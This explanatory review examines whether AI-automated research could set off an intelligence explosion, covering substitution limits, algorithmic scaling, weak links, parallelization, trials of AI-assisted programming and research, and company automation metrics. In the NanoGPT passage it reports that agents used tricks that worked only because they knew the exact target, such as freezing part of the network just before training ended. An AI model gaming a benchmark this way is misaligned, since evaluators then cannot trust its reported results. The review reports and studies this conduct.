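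The answers differ because, relative to pay, computing became far cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies bought far more computing per employee as it got cheaper, which looks like they were substituting it for staff. But they also spent a growing share of their money on computing as large experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace those experiments with more staff.

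The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio never changed. If it did change, both estimates could be wrong, and the frontier-experiments estimate badly so, because the assumption holds constant the number of large experiments that a company can run. A very different estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

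The figure of 2.58 also depends heavily on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price another way, the figure fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a ceiling exists only when the figure is below 1. The new figure is itself too close to 1 for the data to show whether there is a ceiling.

Forethought argues that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, whereas estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two, but automation could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods economists find values nearer to zero, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whichever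 input becomes plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise in this way in days or weeks.

Forethought also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. Abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn from smaller ones and tune every layer of the software, and only one of these has to work. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. Forethought's judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and it presents the whole analysis as a rough research note.

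Forethought thinks the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little early in an intelligence explosion. With costs split evenly, a hundredfold increase in thinking makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 6 times as fast if it is −0.2. The gap widens to 32 times versus 10 for a thousandfold increase, and 316 versus 20 for a hundred-thousandfold increase. An explosion could begin under either value, but it could go far only if ρ were very close to zero. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, counting only cases where effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

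Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease the shortage, because each experiment would yield more. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares this skill in AI systems and human experts, estimates that it doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling the skill doubled the yield of each experiment, one point would raise that yield by about 15%, roughly all the loop needs by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. But the gain applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments, so it would be that large only in a fully automated laboratory. When the new estimate is used in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, this skill alone produces a runaway acceleration in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. That result also depends on an assumption about the kinds of research judgement that *TasteVal* did not measure.

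### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips with models of a given ability, but not more experiments at the size of its largest models, because those models use the better algorithms too. Forethought doubts that research needs such large experiments, because algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even as the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period.

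This reply is weaker if the improvement depended on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that much of it did. Earlier research had estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues took a small model, reversed well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the requirement by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 when combined, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

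They then trained models of several sizes and found that the gains from most improvements did not grow with scale. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older network, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating these results puts the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and more than 350-fold at 2023 budgets. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

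Much of the measured progress after 2017 therefore required no new invention. The transformer's advantage over the older design widened as companies used it with more and more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, these gains would stop too, and the true r would be lower than the estimates suggest.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny even in 2023. The totals are also sensitive to small errors in estimating how the LSTM's performance scales. But the two big changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. Their experiments do not cover reasoning models or anything companies developed after 2023.

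Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version of the problem, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or computing power itself, whichever is smaller. With computing power at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising the quality further, to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

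They also give a reason to think the constraint is less severe in practice. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that suit large training runs, which may be the only reason past algorithms depended on scale. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

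A shortage of chips could also cause researchers to miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small trial and still outperform the alternatives in a large one. That counts against Forethought's hope of learning from smaller experiments, though not decisively. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing small models of several sizes, but they already knew which change to look for.

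Data could run short too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Better filtering of the initial training text seems to bring a one-time gain. But AI could help build the practice tasks that companies use to train their models further, so this shortage might ease as AI improves.

### Weak links across the economy

The substitution formula also applies to the whole economy, with tasks as the inputs. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, every task is a "weak link", meaning that an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

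Suppose a task accounts for 2% of costs and AI makes it free and unlimited. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises to 1 ÷ 0.98 times its former level, a gain of about 2%. If the workers and machines that did the task move to other work, the gain is about 4%. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a lower baseline elasticity of 0.3, which reduces the two gains to 0.9% and 2.9%.

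Jones and Tonetti base this value on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly give elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms replace workers partly by automating further tasks. The history of computers also suggests a low elasticity. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The falling price of computing outweighed its growing use.

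The growth that did occur came mainly from giving machines more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines for already automated tasks improved as they did, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. The figure rests partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers in this early version of the paper may change.

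Each task that passes to machines raises the ceiling on output, because people can then concentrate on the tasks that remain. The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what people could produce alone, assuming that all tasks are equally important and that machines do theirs in unlimited amounts. The same arithmetic applies inside AI research, where Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61.

| Tasks left to people | Ceiling at an elasticity of 0.3 (whole economy) | Ceiling at an elasticity of 0.61 (AI research) |
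|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 720 times | 130,000 times |

At the lower elasticity, automating half of all tasks would raise output less than threefold. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which one to invert.

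Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, accept that such bottlenecks are important, but their headline result leaves them out. In their model, automating 13% of the tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, because they set the elasticity at 1, where slow human tasks cannot hold back the rest. The calculation in which growth becomes infinite within six years also leaves out bottlenecks. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker would contribute less than the last, an effect they call "endogenous dampening".

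They reply that automating new tasks fast enough offsets this drag, because the ceiling then keeps rising. By the table's arithmetic, machines must take over about 38% of the remaining human tasks to double the ceiling if the elasticity is 0.3. For output to keep doubling every year, they must take over that share of the remaining tasks every year and never reach one they cannot learn.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this race with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates the way the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Both sides agree that weak links slow growth and that removing all of them would let it speed up,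 but they disagree about how quickly AI could take over the remaining tasks. Past automation is a poor guide to that speed if AI systems learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips and every task automated, some research steps have to wait for others. The growth equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any period, however short. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably in several rounds.

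Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the equation, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, doing the parts at the same time and combining the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the amount of research labour and equipment available or the amount that can usefully work in parallel, whichever is smaller.

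Two things limit how many chips and AI researchers can usefully work at once. Training runs contain long sequences of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at the same time but don't shorten any of them. AI systems doing research also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. This should be easier for them than for people, because they can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but the number would still be limited.

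After that, the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. The growth equation can illustrate Trammell's three cases. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2.

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never binds. A tenfold improvement in technology then makes growth about 3.2 times as fast.
- If the limit rises more slowly than that, but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the explosion still happens but takes longer. With a limit proportional to A^0.75, a tenfold improvement makes growth about 1.8 times as fast.
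- If the limit rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, here in proportion to A^0.5, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth then stays steady.

If the limit did not bind in the past, past data would give the same r of 2 in every case. Trammell thinks this is roughly true of the past, because a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them. An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion in his model, but no longer sufficient.

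Hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes an experiment in which increasingly large groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on one well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could measure the group size at which agents begin mostly duplicating each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem itself getting harder.

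In a related measurement on NanoGPT, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, METR found that AI agents made improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than human contributors' progress did. The agents' curve comes from a single run and tracks spending, not the number of agents, so it can't show whether more agents would have got in each other's way or simply run out of easy ideas.

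Trammell's limit also applies only to gains from adding researchers. If each AI researcher becomes more capable, research can speed up without more of them working at once.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could overcome all of these limits without the rest of the economy speeding up as much. The loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, but raising output elsewhere takes broad ones.

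Broad capabilities accelerate along with the algorithms if each 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency keeps raising them by the same percentage. But this effect may shrink. Suppose that every 10% gain in efficiency makes efficiency grow 2% faster but also reduces the effect on broad capabilities by 3%. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 1% with each such gain, even while AI research sustains its own acceleration.

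The gains from self-improving AI will probably shrink somewhat as they spread from AI research to other work. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so AI systems can easily practise on such problems, and computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Other practical work may lack the data that AI would need to learn it. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. They suggest that it could solve old puzzles in mathematics and bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

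Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress suddenly. A narrow system working to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. A system using that algorithm could learn other kinds of work without the large datasets they now require.

### Lossy self-improvement

In the 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, brings several of these limits together. He accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but a runaway loop also requires that models keep improving themselves, that each generation brings larger gains than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency. Lambert expects losses throughout, and progress that will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

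His first objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together. Lambert reckons that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for designing models automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but did not change his job.

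Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, and illustrates them with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If 90% of a job becomes instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. This is the ceiling formula with ρ = −1. He observes that one researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day.

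Copies of the same model also tend to come up with the same solutions. Trammell shares this concern and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But he expects companies to eventually learn to make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams.

The last friction Lambert lists is that people allocate computing power and are unlikely to commit billions of dollars' worth of it to experiments that AI runs from start to finish. He does not consider this a large obstacle.

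Lambert's argument rests on experience rather than measurements, and much of it concerns a period when people still direct the agents. It applies less to an AI system that could choose the tasks itself, though he expects such a system to struggle with the same problem.

### Which limits would stop the loop

On a fixed stock of chips, scarce computing power would end the acceleration for any ρ below zero, although progress would continue. The value of ρ determines how much progress speeds up before then. At ρ = −1 it would barely speed up, while at −0.1 it could become dozens or even hundreds of times faster before its speed levelled off. Algorithms that need ever larger training runs would also end the acceleration, unless AI researchers found algorithms that work with small runs. More chips would ease both limits, so in a loop that includes chip production, the limits would only slow the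 acceleration. AI progress would then depend on how quickly industry can supply chips and electricity.

Weak links would delay the acceleration, by decades in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but would stop it for good only if AI could never do some essential tasks. Trammell's limit could also either delay the acceleration or stop it. Growth would speed up more slowly if methods of coordination improved quickly, and would hold steady if they improved only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Human supervision and contests over computing power would slow the loop for as long as companies chose to keep people in charge. A gap between narrow and broad capabilities could keep an intelligence explosion from having much effect on other research or on physical output, though it would not slow AI research itself.

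## Controlled tests of AI doing research

The strength of the loop depends on how much research effort AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues had to take that figure from what Anthropic's staff said about their own work. Controlled tests measure it by comparing people doing the same kind of work with and without AI, or by comparing an AI agent, which carries out many steps on its own, with people who have worked on the same problem.

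### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. In it, 16 programmers did 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

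Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

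Most of the causes that Becker and colleagues consider likely are specific to this setting. The programmers knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. AI might well have helped someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code. In an earlier trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 engineers a set task and found that AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

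When METR (2026) repeated its trial from August 2025 with newer tools, its estimates changed from a slowdown to a speedup. The new trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

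METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer holds back the tenth task, the trial will show no saving. METR notes that only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to have been affected, which limits the bias, but the people missing from the trial are probably those who use AI most.

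METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Participants who ran several agents at once could not say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR is therefore changing the design, and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The last option would make it easier to keep hard tasks in the trial but harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

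### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

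The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. But the display may add little to the project, and the researcher would never have built it without AI.

If value is the better guide to research effort, the loop is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Replacing their fourfold speed-up with a twofold gain would halve the loop strength from 0.56 to 0.28, further below the threshold of 1. But Anthropic's staff may gain more from AI than the people METR surveyed.

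Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed people down. The comparison is loose because the two groups did different work. However, the trial's participants also believed they were saving time. METR looked closely at seven people whose answers implied at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

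Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. A survey also can't establish what the same person would have done without AI. Records of actual work avoid only some of these problems. METR (2026) analysed how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026, and estimated that it sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this range as a soft upper bound on the true gain, since people choose to give AI the tasks it does well.

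### What more spending on agents buys

These studies all concern people working with AI. A fully automated loop would need agents that make progress alone and at lower cost than people. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people for the same money only below that budget.

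METR tried the measure on a public contest to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate the labor involved, METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind every record. Both methods gave estimates of very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement in recent records, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimates leave out much of the time people spent thinking, talking and reading about ideas, so the true cost could be much higher.

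METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and up to 32 powerful chips to improve on a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their code, because training times vary by chance. The other four models made real gains and had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. People typically achieved that much with one or two contributions.

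The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

But the table also shows that returns fall quickly, and that result does not depend on the human cost. The agent and human have made the same gain at the horizon, so dividing each horizon by the human cost in its row gives the agent's gain at that level of spending. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.16% after $160, 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so the last $7,100 added only about 0.02 percentage points.

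According to METR, an agent that can make only the easy improvements can find them faster than a person, but once they run out, a second agent of the same kind finds little more. People work more slowly but keep finding improvements. Over the range METR studied, the human effort needed for each 1% cut in training time stayed roughly constant as training time halved, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

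The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but that these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. GPT-5.5 found a faster way to feed text to the chips, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". Most of the other ideas were small adjustments to settings, which are less likely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 alone tried around 650 variants. Both agents also used tricks that worked only because they knew the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before training ended.

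The agents' results might understate what AI can do, for several reasons. METR's setup was wasteful, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI, so some of the easy gains were gone. METR also did not test people and agents working together, which could be much better than either alone. On the other hand, the companies may have trained their models on this very contest, which would make the agents look better than they are. The contest is also a single problem, and NanoGPT is far smaller than any leading model.

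If an agent's returns on spending fell no faster than people's, it would have no expenditure horizon, because more money would never make people the better choice. METR notes that if this became true across AI research, AI would have reached what Cotra calls parity.

### Unpublished research questions

The NanoGPT contest gives agents a question and a way to score each answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. It gave them the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

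One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and further credit for experiments to write a paper good enough for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

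The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated, the data too narrow, the writing almost impossible to follow and the contribution too small. The agent working on tables had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

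The agents had enough ideas at the start but abandoned them too soon. Both reviewers thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and, with about 110 hours left, never tried a fundamentally new one. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the AI model unspent.

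A separate AI reviewer repeatedly declined to accept the agents' drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent found better data and spent all its money in just over two days. The design may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way, while the agents had only days. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. The researchers point out that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement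 is near, and they have released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can check their interpretation.

The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know who wrote them. Three papers written by AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But review decisions are partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company could submit many AI papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

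### Novices in a biology laboratory

None of these tests involve physical work, which matters for whether AI would speed up research in other fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on laboratory tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. A randomly chosen half could use the best AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

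The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

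The more detailed results favored the AI users. They succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the range includes the possibility that AI has no effect.

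AI helped most where people needed step-by-step instructions. It did worse at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI users' confidence in AI fell, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The gap between benchmark and laboratory results could narrow with better models, since the AI made some of the mistakes in the laboratory.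 The trial's models are now more than a year old, but the review, from September 2026, still cites the trial as evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory. The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and do most of the research.

### When the work has an automatic score

Claude Opus 4.8 found a real improvement to NanoGPT but could not produce an acceptable paper on either open-ended question. The two tests differ in many other ways, but automatic scoring plausibly explains much of the gap. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes and produces a score, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no comparable way to check whether a dataset was too narrow or a failed idea deserved a second attempt.

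Getting a score is also expensive for some of the most important questions in AI. METR notes that researchers may not know whether a new training method works on the largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on a run. They can test it on small models first, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements have much larger effects at scale.

How strongly these results count against a fast loop therefore depends on how much AI progress requires open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a measured quantity. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the proportions at the leading companies. If most progress comes from improving measured quantities, agents could speed it up considerably without learning to choose good questions, at least until the easy improvements run out. The gains would then be mostly narrow, in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

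Better AI reviewers could weaken the distinction. If an AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies can use its verdicts as a score and train agents to raise that score. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations never accepted a draft, and the human experts agreed with it. However, both papers were poor, so the reviewer might reject everything. It was also too lenient, usually rating the papers a "weak reject" when the experts had no doubt that they should be rejected. Testing such reviewers on good papers as well as bad ones would show whether they can provide the missing score.

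## What AI companies' own records show

Controlled tests are small and cover only a few kinds of work. AI companies can see everything their researchers do, but they choose which figures to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them. The table gives the main figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have tracked over time. The figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes.

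| Company | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
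| Anthropic | Speed-up that Claude achieves on a fixed piece of training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Workdays of agent running time per workday of human labour | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

All five figures have risen steeply, but none of them measures how fast the companies' models improve.

### Code, delegated work and agent hours

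Code is an input to research, and writing more of it does not necessarily accomplish more. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done without AI, as METR found in its survey of technical workers. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

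The R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI designed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or AL4, and none of it was at AL5.

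Anthropic's own models rate the work, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The jump in Claude-led work from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a model that needs only slightly less supervision can move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4. The share of work Claude leads also does not determine how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest went no faster than before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

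OpenAI's figure of 3.1 has a similar weakness. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that it measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour when it finds something. Researchers do value the help, though. The median user in OpenAI's research organisation uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year.

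Cunningham and colleagues cite the steepest OpenAI figure, a hundredfold rise over six months in the share of research computing used for internal coding by AI. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and it can't rise a hundredfold again.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

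Researchers at OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company's computing power had grown too. That month OpenAI moved its newest model, Astra, into more secure research environments, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models expanded to offset about 85% of the fall, which suggests that chips are still scarce there.

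### Scored tasks and research judgement

In Anthropic's training-code test, Claude receives a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Clark, in *Import AI 455* (2026), lists the average speed-ups: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4, 16.5 for Opus 4.5, 30 for Opus 4.6 and 52 for Mythos Preview. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

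The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training. Also, once the program nears the limits of the hardware, even a much better model will score about the same.

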